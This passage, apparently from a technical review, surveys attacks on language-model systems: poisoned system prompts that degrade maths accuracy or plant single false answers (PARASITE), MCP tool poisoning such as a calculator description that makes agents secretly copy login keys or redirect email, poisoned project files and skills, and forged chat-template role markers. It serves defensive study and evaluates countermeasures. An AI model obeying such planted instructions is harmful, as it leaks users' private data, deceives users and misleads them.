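In tests by Li and colleagues, hundreds of ordinary exchanges did little to weaken a poisoned prompt. They simulated conversations of up to 500 turns on MATH, sending the history with each new request and summarising it when it grew too long. The two reasoning models mostly stayed below 15% accuracy throughout. The other two recovered slightly, more so when the poisoned text appeared in the conversation instead of under the system role. Ye and colleagues found that text looks most like system text at the start of the context. A system prompt stays there, so a long conversation doesn't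 push it into a weaker position.

Users couldn't easily repair the damage either. Accuracy stayed very low when the researchers gave Gemini-2.5-flash correct worked examples in the user's message or asked it to think step by step. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without an example, which left the attacker's pattern of reasoning as the only one available, was especially unhelpful. Accuracy was then 1.8% with wrong examples in the system prompt and 2.4% with flawed reasoning.

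The only defence they tested was developed for prompt injection. It repeats the original instructions in every user message and tells the model to follow them strictly. Accuracy remained close to zero.

### PARASITE and the single wrong answer

The attacker Pham and Le describe wants the assistant to work well, since nobody would keep using a marketplace prompt that ruined every answer. The poisoned prompt is meant to mislead the model about one chosen question, however the user words it, without affecting other answers. Pham and Le's examples of targets include an election and the safety of vaccines.

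PARASITE searches for such a prompt in two stages, using only the model's outputs. In the first stage, GPT-4o-mini writes a candidate prompt, and the program tests it on paraphrases of the target question and on 20 ordinary questions. The score is

S = (share of ordinary questions answered correctly) − (share of target questions without the attacker's answer)

A perfect attack scores 1. The helper model reads an analysis of the failures and writes another candidate prompt. The highest-scoring prompt goes on to the second stage, where the program estimates which words matter most, tries small misspellings and synonyms for them, and keeps a change if it improves the combined result. Pham and Le put the cost at about $2 per target question.

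In their main experiment, they counted any wrong answer to the target question as a success. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer under an ordinary, hand-written prompt, then tested the poisoned prompts on new paraphrases of the target and on 1,000 other questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The models had previously answered half of the other questions incorrectly, which partly explains the low starting scores in the last column.

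| Model | F1 on target question, ordinary → poisoned prompt | F1 on other questions, ordinary → poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.00 → 28.15 | 52.11 → 43.99 |
| Llama2-13B | 96.50 → 32.66 | 85.00 → 66.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.47 → 34.94 | 56.74 → 50.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.28 → 52.44 | 68.22 → 71.44 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.55 → 69.47 | 69.15 → 61.00 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 70%, comes from the DeepSeek result. The GPT-4o-mini result is closest to the intended attack. Its target score nearly halved and its score on other questions did not fall, although Pham and Le tried only ten target questions on each commercial model. On Llama2-13B, the attack also lowered the score on unrelated questions by about 18 points, and adding more ordinary questions to the search did not reverse the drop. Pham and Le take this to mean that changing a model's answer about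 one thing inevitably affects its answers about related things.

Making a model give one particular false answer proved harder. On multiple-choice questions with two options, the poisoned prompts raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for the attacker's answer from 41.52 to 73.03. When the model answered in its own words, they raised the score by less than four points, from 58.55 with the ordinary prompt to 62.18, although Pham and Le reported that the attack remained highly effective.

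All the models attacked in the study are now well out of date, and GPT-5 appears only as a detector. The attack worked on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, which gives no reason to think that size alone protects a model, but nobody has shown the same result on a current frontier system. The tests also covered only single questions, not conversations.

#### Why an ordinary quality test misses it

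A team usually checks a prompt by running it on a sample of typical questions. If a topic comes up once in 10,000 questions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even if the sample included it, the team would see one more wrong answer among many and have little reason to connect it with the prompt.

Users could detect some of these prompts by the drop in scores on other questions. A team would notice an 18-point drop if it compared the poisoned prompt with a clean version, but someone who downloads a prompt has no clean version to compare it with.

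Inspecting a system prompt may not reveal that it is poisoned. Automatic filters, including GPT-5 acting as a judge, flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts, and using a model to correct or paraphrase them did not reliably remove the effect. Rejecting every prompt with spelling mistakes would exclude many legitimate ones, since Pham and Le found such mistakes in the system prompts of real AI products. They did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything wrong.

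### Is this a failure of the model?

xAI blamed the July incident on Grok's system prompt and not on the underlying language model. There is a good argument for treating most poisoned prompts this way. The model receives text marked as coming from the system and has no means of checking who typed it. An application would be of little use if its model ignored the developer's rules, and a model that let a reminder in the user's message override the system prompt would be easier to attack by direct injection. On this view, the failure belongs to whoever let the wrong person edit a configuration file.

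The May edit to Grok fits that description well, but obedience to the system role explains only part of the experimental evidence. Auto-SPP leaves the developer's original instructions in the prompt, so they have the same rank as the contrary text. The models followed the contrary text even though the instruction hierarchy gave them no reason to prefer it.

Li and colleagues also ran their attacks with the application's instructions in the ordinary conversation instead of the system role. Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on MATH still fell, from 93.8% to 0.4%, and the reminder failed again. Li and colleagues attribute the reminder's failure to a strong preference for system text over user text, but here the reminder and the poisoned instructions were both user text. The models may have given more weight to an explicit demand for wrong answers than to a general request for right ones, regardless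 of where the demand appeared.

PARASITE relies even less on the model obeying a planted instruction. In one of Pham and Le's examples, the poisoned prompt asks for accurate and concise answers to general-knowledge questions. It doesn't mention the physicist Christian Doppler, yet under this prompt DeepSeek-7B describes him as German when he was Austrian. The model's knowledge of Doppler is unstable enough that a slightly odd request for accuracy can change its answer, which is a weakness in the model even if an attacker found the wording.

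Better models could help against some of these attacks. Li and colleagues propose that a model should flag contradictions between the system prompt and the user's request. But legitimate prompts often contradict what users ask for. A tutoring program may refuse to give a student the answer, and a quiz writer may need plausible wrong answers. A narrower rule would forbid any application's prompt from making the model present false answers as true. OpenAI could impose such a rule because, in its scheme, the company's own messages outrank those of the application's developer. The rule might have stopped the contrary instructions in the MATH experiment, but it would not catch PARASITE's prompts, which contain no order to lie.

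### Checking the prompt before and after release

#### Review

If a second person has to approve every change to the prompt, no single employee can alter it. xAI already had a review process in May 2025, so the rule is only useful if the software that deploys the prompt enforces it. The Amazon Q attacker got around human review by obtaining a credential that could write directly to the repository. AWS therefore advises its customers not to run automatic builds on changes from untrusted contributors, and to revoke write permissions that a build doesn't need. Wiz's *CodeBreach* recommends a separate, narrowly limited token for each project.

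These settings are easy to get wrong. Six months after the Amazon Q release, AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) described four more of the company's repositories in which a faulty filter on who could trigger a build might have let in inappropriate code.

A reviewer must also recognise a bad change. Most people would catch an instruction to give wrong answers, but fewer would catch the decimal example, because its conclusion is correct. Li and colleagues propose having a separate, trusted model audit the facts and reasoning in a prompt's examples. They did not test this, and the low detection rates for PARASITE suggest such an audit would work better on false statements than on strange wording.

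#### Signing

A digital signature lets a program confirm that a prompt exactly matches the version that the holder of a private key approved. Li and colleagues recommend checking a signature or checksum before deploying an application. The check would detect an edit made on the server after approval, provided the attacker couldn't also change the checking program or the key.

A signature doesn't show that the approved text was safe. If AWS had signed version 1.84.0 automatically on release, the signature would have covered the malicious code too. It would also cover a marketplace prompt that its author poisoned before signing. Even a prompt that passes a signature check at start-up could still change on its way to the model provider.

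In an agent, a signature on the stored system prompt also doesn't cover the tool descriptions and project files that load beside it.

#### Version records

A complete history of the prompt shows who changed what and when, and lets the company restore a known version. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub so that outsiders could examine each change. xAI says the repository covers both the chat assistant and the bot on X.

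Two months later, the instruction that xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from that public history, as Willison pointed out. xAI was updating the repository by hand. He recommended that it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes into use, since a person can forget to record the change that caused the trouble. An accurate record shortens the investigation after a bad prompt reaches users, but it doesn't stop the prompt from reaching them.

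#### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and compares the answers. It can catch an edit that a reviewer missed, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the text. A few dozen questions would have revealed the collapse in mathematics, and probably Grok's remarks about South Africa in May, which appeared in answers to questions on unrelated subjects. The test has to run on the deployed system as well as before release, or an edit that bypasses the release process will bypass the test too. xAI's promised round-the-clock monitoring team would serve part of the same purpose, but it responds to answers that users may already have seen.

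Against an attack like PARASITE, testing a larger random sample of questions is an inefficient way to find one wrong answer. The same effort is better used on questions that someone would have a motive to corrupt, such as those about elections, medicines or a company's competitors, with each one asked in several ways. The attacker may still have picked something that isn't on the list. For a downloaded prompt, a team can write its own version from a description of the task, without copying any wording, and compare the two. The team's version provides the missing baseline, and if it does equally well, there is no reason to install the downloaded one.

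## Tool descriptions, project files and skills loaded at start-up

A company can protect its own system prompt and still have agents that partly follow instructions written by outsiders. When a developer connects a tool server, clones a repository or installs a skill, the harness may load text written by a stranger into every later session. Much of this text has the same authority as the system prompt or the user's own messages.

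### How a tool server's text reaches the model

Until July 2026, every connection to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server began with a handshake, described in Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025). The harness sent an "initialize" request listing the protocol version and features it supported. The server replied with its own version, features and name, and with a text called "instructions" if its developer chose to include one. The harness confirmed it was ready, and could then ask for the server's lists of tools, resources and prompts.

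The specification of 28 July 2026 removed this handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries the version and features, so a harness can ask for the list of tools straight away. The instructions now arrive in the reply to a new request, server/discover. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), every server must answer this request, but harnesses don't have to make it. A harness that skips it never receives the instructions, as modelcontextprotocol.info's *Server Instructions in Practice* notes. It still receives the tool descriptions. A harness that supports both versions can use the old handshake when it connects to an older server.

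The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification puts different parties in control of tools, resources and prompts, which affects how easily a poisoned one reaches the model.

| What the server offers | Who decides when to use it | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (general guidance on the server) | The harness's developer | The whole text, possibly in the system prompt, or nothing |
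| Tools (functions the model can call) | The model | Names, descriptions and argument schemas, before any call |
| Resources (data, such as files, that the server offers) | The application | The content, once the application attaches it |
| Prompts (ready-made request templates) | The user | The completed template, once the user selects it |

A poisoned tool description usually needs only a connection to the tool's server to take effect, whereas the user has to pick a poisoned prompt template first. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher's 2025 post, demonstrates this in Claude Desktop, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. A line planted in a tool's definition took effect when the user asked for the sum of one and one.

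### The poisoned calculator

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described an attack it called tool poisoning, in which the payload sits in a tool's description. Its example was a tool for adding two numbers. The code did nothing harmful, but the tool took a third argument, a text field with a vague name. A block in the description, marked as important, instructed the agent to read the editor's MCP settings and a file from the folder that holds the user's login keys, and to put the contents of both in that field. It also instructed the agent to talk about the mathematics of addition and not to mention the files.

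In the code editor Cursor, the attack began when the user asked for a sum. The model already had the tool's description in its context and followed it, reading the files and then calling the calculator with the two numbers and the stolen text. The harness passed these arguments to the server, as it would for any call, which gave the text to whoever ran the server. The user saw an ordinary addition. Cursor's interface showed the tool but not its description.

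Another version of the attack used two servers, one providing a trusted email tool and the other the attacker's calculator. In the calculator's description, the attacker falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to a particular address. The agent then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not need to call the calculator for this to happen.

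This works because most harnesses place all the tool descriptions in one block of context, so one tool's description can affect how the agent uses the others. Denying the calculator permission to run would not have protected the email. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post concludes that the risk is a property of the whole session rather than any single server, since users routinely combine tools from several servers.

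Claude Code loads tool names first and descriptions on demand, which should reduce this kind of interference, because an agent sending an email would have little reason to look up a calculator. An attacker can respond by giving the tool a name that seems relevant to many tasks, or by using the server's instructions text, if the harness loads it.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A user who reads a description before installing a tool has checked only that day's version. Security researchers call a tool a "rug pull" if it behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to change its list of tools. The server should notify any harness that has subscribed to such changes, and the harness then requests the list again. This sequence doesn't include a step for the user to approve the new text, so the harness has to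 add one.

The July 2026 revision also affects how soon changes reach the harness. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, each list now carries a suggested lifetime, during which the harness can reuse its saved copy. In the specification's example, a tool list has a lifetime of five minutes. Reusing a saved copy delays both a poisoned update and its correction. The protocol defines no notification for changes to the instructions text, so a harness receives them only when it next fetches the text.

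Servers that run on the user's own machine can also change through automatic updates. Users typically install one by copying a block of settings from the server's web page into the harness's configuration file, according to *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Those settings can include an option to download the newest version at every launch. Most harnesses start each configured server automatically, so a new description can arrive without the user installing anything.

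Checking a server from one account may also miss poisoned descriptions that it shows to another account. The specification lets a server vary its list of tools according to the caller's authorisation, so that people see only the tools they may use. A malicious operator could use this to show clean descriptions to a reviewer and poisoned ones to a customer.

### Instructions in names and schemas

A reviewer who reads only a tool's description misses some of what the model receives. The blog Embrace The Red reports extracting part of Claude Desktop's system prompt, which also contained the tools' titles and parameter names. The specification recommends that tool names have at most 128 characters and use only letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots, which still leaves room for a short command.

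The argument schema has more space for planted instructions. Since July 2026, it may use any keyword in the JSON Schema standard, including free-text titles, comments and default values. Whether all of these reach the model depends on the harness. A schema can also help an attack without containing a command. In the calculator example, the stolen data left through the text field, and a reviewer could have asked why addition needed that field.

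An attacker can also put a short instruction in a file name and leave the file itself clean, because an agent reads every name when it lists a folder. Some payloads use characters that the interface does not display, so a reviewer who checks every field by eye will still miss them.

### Seven MCP clients compared

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) report testing four poisoned tools in November 2025 on seven MCP clients, which are harnesses that can connect to MCP servers. One tool was nearly a copy of the Invariant Labs calculator. Another claimed priority over all other tools so that it could log what the user asked for. The other two tried to produce a misleading link and to make the agent download and run a script.

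For three of the attacks, the results were as follows.

| Attack | Succeeded | Partly succeeded, or depended on permissions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensitive files | Cursor | Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Langflow | Claude Desktop, Cline, Continue |
| Log the user's activity | Cursor | Claude Desktop, Langflow | Claude Code, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI |
| Run a remote script | Cursor, Cline | Langflow | Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Continue, Gemini CLI |

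Cursor also produced the misleading link. Continue partly limited the damage by showing the real address when the user hovered over the link. The command-line clients had some protection because they display plain text. Cursor asked the user to approve reading the file but did not warn of the risk, so the approval did not help much.

The harnesses did not all run the same model, so these results are not a ranking of the harnesses themselves. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue all ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline ran it alongside a Grok model. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used Claude Opus 4, and Cursor used its default selection of several models. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the blocked attacks to the model refusing, not to any check in the client. A user who switched models in Cursor might therefore get quite different results.

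The refusals also do not show that these models would resist a new payload. The calculator had been public for about seven months, long enough for developers to train against it. A model might refuse to copy login keys into a calculator because it has memorised that attack, but still follow a less familiar instruction from the same source.

### Attacks through each part of a server

Zhao and colleagues took a broader view of what a malicious server can do, identifying twelve categories of attack across six server components. Every server has metadata, configuration and start-up code, and each of these has one category of attack. Tools, resources and prompts are optional, and each has three categories, because an attacker can poison its description, the code behind it or the output it returns.

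Several of these categories work without deceiving a model. The recommended settings for a server can give it access to the user's entire file system, and its start-up code can run malware as soon as the harness launches the server. A more discerning model would not prevent either, because the damage happens outside its context.

A malicious local server already runs code on the victim's machine, so in many cases the attacker may have little reason to poison its description as well, unless the user runs the server in a sandbox. A remote server normally receives only the arguments the agent sends it, but an attacker can use its description to try to exploit the agent's access to files, email and other tools. A poisoned description also leaves no malicious code for an ordinary malware scanner to find.

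A server's name can mislead the model too. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a user has both the genuine PayPal server and a malicious one with "official" in its name, and the model may choose the wrong one. Under the specification, a server's self-reported name is unverified and should not be used in security decisions.

Zhao and colleagues built a working server for each category and tested them with several combinations of harness and model. They found that the attacks worked even against advanced combinations, and that success depended on the harness's design, the model's safety training and the user's awareness. They also found that an attacker could generate large numbers of malicious servers at almost no cost. By August 2025, more than 16,000 MCP servers were publicly available. The community had written most of them, and the sites that hosted them had no robust auditing process.

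### Whether a poisoned description keeps working

Most tests of tool poisoning give the agent a one-step task, but real tasks can take dozens of steps, and the attacker can't always choose when the payload takes effect. In *SEAL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a poisoned description still influences the agent late in a task.

Zhou and colleagues tested a malicious tool that posed as a translator for damaged text. Its description told the agent to call it whenever such text appeared. They inserted damaged text at one chosen round of a 20-round task and repeated each test 20 times. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored the instruction from the start. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes followed it in early rounds but almost never in later ones. They attribute the decline to the agent losing track of the condition as its context grew.

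They then built an optimised attack, SEAL, and compared it with the plain description in seven scenarios. This gave 52 runs per model, each with the trigger at a different point in the task. One version of SEAL also requires the attacker to plant text in content that another tool retrieves. The other relies on the tool's description and takes effect when the agent encounters contradictory information. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent called the malicious tool at the right moment.

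| Attack | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 4 of 52 (8%) | 38 of 52 (73%) |
| SEAL with planted text | 39 of 52 (75%) | 47 of 52 (90%) |
| SEAL triggered by a contradiction | 41 of 52 (79%) | 40 of 52 (77%) |

The Qwen results support the paper's claim that plain tool poisoning is unreliable in long tasks and that a better payload can make it effective again. The Llama results support the claim much less, because the plain description already worked in nearly three-quarters of runs and the contradiction version added only two successes. Long tasks may give some protection against a simple payload, but how much seems to depend heavily on the model.

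Both models are small and old by the standards of October 2026. Zhou and colleagues also tested the payloads on newer systems and report that the version with planted text remained effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash. The contradiction version transferred less well.

Li and colleagues found no comparable decline when they poisoned a system prompt, even after hundreds of turns. This may be because their payload applied to every question, whereas the false translator's description applied only under a particular condition, so the agent had to retain the rule and detect when it applied. Different models and tasks could also explain the difference.

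### Project instruction files

An attacker doesn't need a tool server if the target's agent loads instructions from the project. AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the rule files for editors such as Cursor contain details such as naming conventions, the test command and folders the agent should leave alone.

A contributor to a public project could propose a useful change to its documentation and add one malicious line to AGENTS.md. If the maintainer concentrates on the code and approves the proposal, everyone who downloads the new version gets the line. Each developer's agent then loads it at the start of the next session, whatever the task. A developer can also encounter a poisoned file by opening an unfamiliar repository to evaluate it, or by copying editor rules that someone recommended.

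The file's place in the context also helps the attacker. In Claude Code, its text has the same authority as a user message and remains after compaction, whereas an instruction in an issue has no effect until the agent reads that issue.

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) tested 314 payloads against Cursor as it was that year and reported attack success rates from 66.9% to 84.1%, depending on the scenario. These rates are far higher than those Ying and colleagues measured for most payload templates on AgentDojo, where the planted text arrived in tool results. The two studies used different agents, models and goals, so the gap does not measure only the effect of where the text was planted. But one would expect a higher rate when a payload sits in a file that the agent is supposed to obey.

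A poisoned project file does not always give an attacker new power. Anyone who can change AGENTS.md can usually change the code as well, so they could put a malicious command in the test script and wait for the developer to run it. But a poisoned file can take effect earlier, because the agent can read it as soon as the developer starts a session, before anyone has decided to run the project's code. It may also be harder to notice, because reviewers and malware scanners are more used to looking for dangerous code than for a dangerous sentence in a coding style guide.

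Editors have some protection against projects that run code when opened. Visual Studio Code's Workspace Trust, for example, stops a project from running tasks automatically until the user marks it as trusted, which they may do just to make the editor work properly. A project file can also be the result of an earlier attack, in which planted text led an agent to edit its own instructions.

### Skills and progressive loading

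A skill is a package of instructions for a particular kind of job, such as filling in PDF forms or preparing a software release. It has a name, a short description and a longer body, and it may include scripts for the agent to run. Users can write their own skills or install other people's.

Harnesses load a skill in stages to save space in the context window. When the user installs it, only its name and description enter the system prompt. The model compares these with each request. If the skill seems relevant, the harness loads its full instructions and the agent follows them. A user with 50 skills therefore has 50 short descriptions in the context of every session, but a skill's full instructions only when a task calls for them.

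An attacker can put a payload in either the skill's description or its body. A payload in the description is present in every session and has the same authority as system text, but it must be short and is where a reviewer is most likely to look. The body has plenty of room to hide a payload among legitimate instructions, but the payload has no effect until the agent loads the skill. The attacker can make loading more likely by describing the skill as useful for many kinds of task. Zhao and colleagues call the equivalent trick in tool descriptions "selection inducement".

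Progressive loading also complicates testing. Suppose a security team installs a skill for software releases and then asks the agent ordinary programming questions. If none of these questions makes the agent load the skill's body, the team has tested only the description. The body may also direct the agent to a script, so a proper review has to cover the entire package.

### Why the agent can't simply ignore these instructions

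An agent can aim to ignore any commands in a web page or an issue, but that rule doesn't work for text loaded at start-up. Users install project files and skills for the instructions they contain, so these would be useless if the agent treated them only as information.

Tool servers can also give an agent instructions. A Model Context Protocol (2025) blog post recommends putting guidance that should always apply in the system prompt. It reports a test of 40 sessions in which an agent had to review code on GitHub in a particular sequence of steps. GPT-5-mini followed the sequence in 8 of 10 sessions with server instructions and 2 of 10 without them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 with them and all 10 without. The groups are small, and according to a calculation on modelcontextprotocol.info, the combined difference could be due to chance, although the result for GPT-5-mini probably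 is not. If the effect is real, the server's developer used third-party text to change what the agent did, which is also what an attacker wants to do.

The wording of an instruction does not reliably show whether it is legitimate or malicious either. One of the blog post's legitimate examples states that exporting data requires a file-writing tool from a different server. The poisoned calculator's description likewise listed another server's email tool as a requirement. Both present a technical rule about a tool that the instruction's author does not own. They differ in where the data goes and whether the user would agree to it.

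*Skill-Inject*, a benchmark of attacks through skills, contains 30 obvious injections and 41 that depend on context. An order to delete the user's files, for example, is suspicious in almost any skill. An instruction to copy a project to a remote server is harder to judge, because it would be normal in a backup skill if the server belonged to the user's company but theft if it belonged to the skill's author. Refusing every such instruction would break legitimate skills, and accepting them all would make a model easy to exploit.

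Making the source of text clearer to the model, the obvious remedy for role confusion, would only partly solve the problem. The model could correctly identify a skill's author as the source of a sentence and still be unable to determine whether the user had authorised the action it describes.

### Fixes for start-up text

#### Showing the full text

The easiest fix is to show users the text the agent receives. The MCP specification advises applications to make clear which tools the model can use, and the 2025 blog post recommends that harnesses show server instructions to users and let users turn them off. Anyone who read the calculator's full description would probably have noticed the instruction to open the login keys.

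A user with ten servers might have a hundred tool descriptions, most of them dull and harmless, and is unlikely to read them all carefully. Even a careful reader can't easily judge a plausible technical rule about an unfamiliar tool.

The arguments of a tool call are often easier to judge, because they are specific to what the user has just asked for. The specification recommends that the harness show them to the user before sending them to the server. In the calculator attack, the display would have shown the contents of a key file next to two small numbers. This check works only if the display includes the complete arguments, however long, and the user reads them. Huang and colleagues warn that people who approve many actions in a row get tired and start to approve them in batches. Some harnesses also let the user approve a tool permanently, which removes the check for every later call.

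#### Pinning

Pinning protects against later changes. When the user approves a server, the harness computes a hash, a short value that changes if any character of the approved text changes. It recomputes the hash whenever it fetches the text again. If T₀ is the approved text, T₁ the new text and H the hash function, the harness loads T₁ without asking only when

H(T₁) = H(T₀)

Otherwise it keeps the new text out of the context, shows the user what has changed and asks for a decision.

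For an MCP server, T should include the instructions text and each tool's name, description and complete schema. If T covers only the descriptions, an attacker can put the payload in another field. The harness should also sort the tools first, because the specification recommends a consistent order but does not require one. For a server on the user's own machine, the harness needs to pin the software version as well, which means turning off automatic updates. For a project file, T has to include every file it imports, and for a skill, the scripts.

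Pinning would have stopped a harmless calculator from turning into a poisoned one without the user's knowledge. Like a signature, it does nothing if the first version was poisoned, and it doesn't check the results a tool returns or what a remote server does with the data it receives. It can also produce many warnings. If a user has 100 tools and each description changes once every three months, the user will get an approval request about once a day, nearly always for a harmless update. Many users would soon stop reading the changes. An organisation can reduce this burden by having one person review each update for everybody.

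#### Scanning

Scanners automatically check tool descriptions or skills for signs of an attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, none of the seven clients systematically scanned tool descriptions before accepting them, though Cline warned about some attacks when they occurred. Zhao and colleagues tested existing scanners on malicious servers they had generated and found the scanners insufficient. Embrace The Red had reported earlier, in 2025, that some MCP scanners missed instructions written in invisible characters.

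A scanner can easily look for mentions of key files or claims of priority over other tools. Context-dependent injections will be hard for it to detect, because the text alone does not show whether the user would approve. Most of Pham and Le's poisoned system prompts got past automatic filters, which suggests that some payloads contain nothing that looks like an attack.

Even a fairly good scanner would raise many false alarms if malicious servers were rare. Suppose that 1% of 16,000 public servers were malicious, and that a scanner caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It would flag 144 malicious servers and 792 harmless ones. A marketplace could still use those results to decide which servers a person should inspect, but users who saw the warnings directly would learn that most were wrong.

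Scanning a skill is harder than scanning a tool description, because the scanner has to compare the skill's name, description, body and scripts with each other. For instance, sending files to another machine should be a warning sign in a skill that corrects grammar, but not in one that publishes websites.

#### Scoped authority

A harness could have the agent follow a server's text only on certain subjects, rather than accept or reject the text as a whole. The agent would follow the calculator's description only on how to use the calculator. It would use the number format given there, for example, but disregard anything about login keys or email. The 2025 blog post already includes a similar guideline for developers, which is to leave anything unrelated to the server or its tools out of their server instructions.

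If the model alone enforces the limit, the protection is only as good as the model's judgement. A harness can enforce part of the limit in code. It could block the contents of a private file from going to the calculator's server, or require approval before text from one server influences a call to another. The second rule is hard to apply once all the text is in one context, because the harness can't detect which sentence led the model to make a call. Restrictions on where data may go are easier to check.

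A strict limit would also block useful combinations, such as the export tool that needs another server to save its files. The user could approve that connection once, for those two tools. The harness would have to tie the permission to the server's configured address or to a pinned package, because any server can use any name.

For a project file, a sensible scope might include coding style and the commands for building and testing the project, but not access to other folders or the network. This would stop many attempts to steal data, but not a malicious instruction that stays within the scope, such as one to switch off a security check in the code the agent is writing. The developer would have to catch that when reviewing the agent's work.

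## Forged role markers and tags

A project file or tool description gets much of its influence from the role in which the harness delivers it. An issue or web page normally reaches the model as a tool result, and instructions in a tool result carry no authority. An attacker who can write only to the issue may therefore forge a boundary inside it, so that the tool result seems to end early and the text after it seems to come from the user or the system.

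### Three kinds of imitation

The simplest forgery is a plain-text label, such as "System:", or an official-looking tag that no software uses. One of AgentDojo's standard attacks puts the command between tags labelled as information. If such a label works, it's because the model has seen similar ones in training and infers what it means.

Another kind of forgery copies the format a particular harness uses for its own text. Codex adds its note on the working directory under the user role, so only the note's wording and format distinguish it from what the user typed. A harness also has to show where a tool call ends and its result begins. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that Claude Code marks this boundary with named tags, whereas Codex relies on line breaks. An attacker can learn many such formats by running the harness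 or reading its source code, although those assembled on the vendor's server are harder to recover.

The most direct way to forge a role is to copy the markers in the model's chat template, the fixed pattern that turns a list of messages into one sequence. In Qwen's template, each turn starts with a marker and the name of the role, and ends with another marker. Other pairs of markers enclose tool calls, tool results and the model's reasoning. Anyone can read the template of an open-weight model, but companies usually keep those of closed models private.

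### One marker, two encodings

The marker that opens a turn in Qwen3 is twelve characters long. The tokenizer, which converts text to tokens, can encode it as one reserved token, used only for this marker, or as six ordinary text tokens. Both versions decode to the same twelve characters, so someone reading the server's log can't tell which one the model received.

The model can distinguish the reserved token from the six ordinary tokens because it first looks up a learned list of numbers, the input vector, for each token. During post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the reserved token's vector appears at every genuine boundary between turns. The six ordinary tokens have vectors shaped by all the other text in which they occur.

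An attacker can write the text of a role marker, but the server's tokenizer determines whether that text becomes the reserved token. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that version 0.11.0 of vLLM, a common program for running open models, turns a marker inside a tool result into the reserved token. Some hosted services reject such strings when they appear in a user's content.

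### Attacks that copy the template

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) measured how much a copied chat template adds to an attack. The plain payload was an attention-grabbing opening followed by the attacker's command. The forged version put the opening inside the target model's system markers and the command inside its user markers. Across six open-weight models, forging the markers raised the average attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05% on three of AgentDojo's environments, and from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent.

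These averages combine very different results. On AgentDojo, gpt-oss-120b went from 0.3% to 51.4%, while Llama-4 Maverick went from 1.0% to 17.2%. Grok-2 gained only 1.2 percentage points on InjecAgent, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the weak role markers in its template. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok-2 gained 13.2 points on AgentDojo, close to Llama-4 Maverick's 16.2.

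Forged markers also let an attacker invent a conversation. For each attack, Chang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write a seven-turn exchange in which a fake user explains why an extra action is necessary and a fake assistant agrees to it. With forged markers around each turn, these conversations raised the average attack success rate on InjecAgent to 52.33%. But on AgentDojo, Kimi-K2 obeyed only 13.9% of the commands inside a forged conversation, compared with 29.3% of the simpler forged commands.

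An attacker can't copy a closed model's template so easily. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built Phantom, a program that uses only such models' responses to search for template-like text that works on them. On AgentDojo, Phantom's average attack success rate across seven closed-source agents was 79.76%, compared with 54.09% for copying an official template from a related open model and 39.86% for the information tags. Newer models have since replaced all the GPT, Qwen and Gemini models these agents ran, the newest of which was Gemini 3 Flash.

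Users would often notice Phantom's attacks because their own requests went unfinished. On the office-workspace tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 18.18% of users' requests under Phantom, compared with 75.97% under the information tags. But the harm might already have happened by the time a user noticed. Stripping tags from tool output, the obvious countermeasure, lowered Phantom's attack success rate on Qwen-Flash only from 55.84% to 50.00%.

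Deng and colleagues also tested 942 commercial agents at a major technology company, using payloads in web pages, image metadata and code repositories, and found over 70 vulnerabilities. Some of these flaws let an attacker steal private data or run commands. The total counts distinct flaws rather than successful attempts, so it can't be compared with the benchmark rate. In a separate test, a comment planted on a public web page gave the researchers full control of a cloud desktop operated by Agentbay, an agent service in Alibaba's cloud.

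### Separating the characters from the tokens

A payload with a copied template works better than a plain one, which could be due to its different characters or to the different tokens the model receives. Deng and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by splitting each marker into single characters. On Qwen3-8B, the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. They concluded that the attack depends on tag-like syntax rather than special tokens.

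In September 2026, Zhan and colleagues, a different team from the one behind InjecAgent, reported evidence against that conclusion. They took 400 InjecAgent cases for each of the benchmark's two attack types and tested four open-weight model families. Their forged block closed the tool's turn, opened a system turn containing the attacker's instruction, then reopened a user turn. They prepared each case under these conditions:

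- **Reserved:** the forged markers reach the model as reserved tokens.
- **Split:** the same markers reach it as ordinary tokens, which makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer.
- **Matched:** the markers stay reserved, but ordinary words elsewhere in the tool result are in smaller pieces than usual, so that the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plain text:** ordinary words such as "System" replace the markers.

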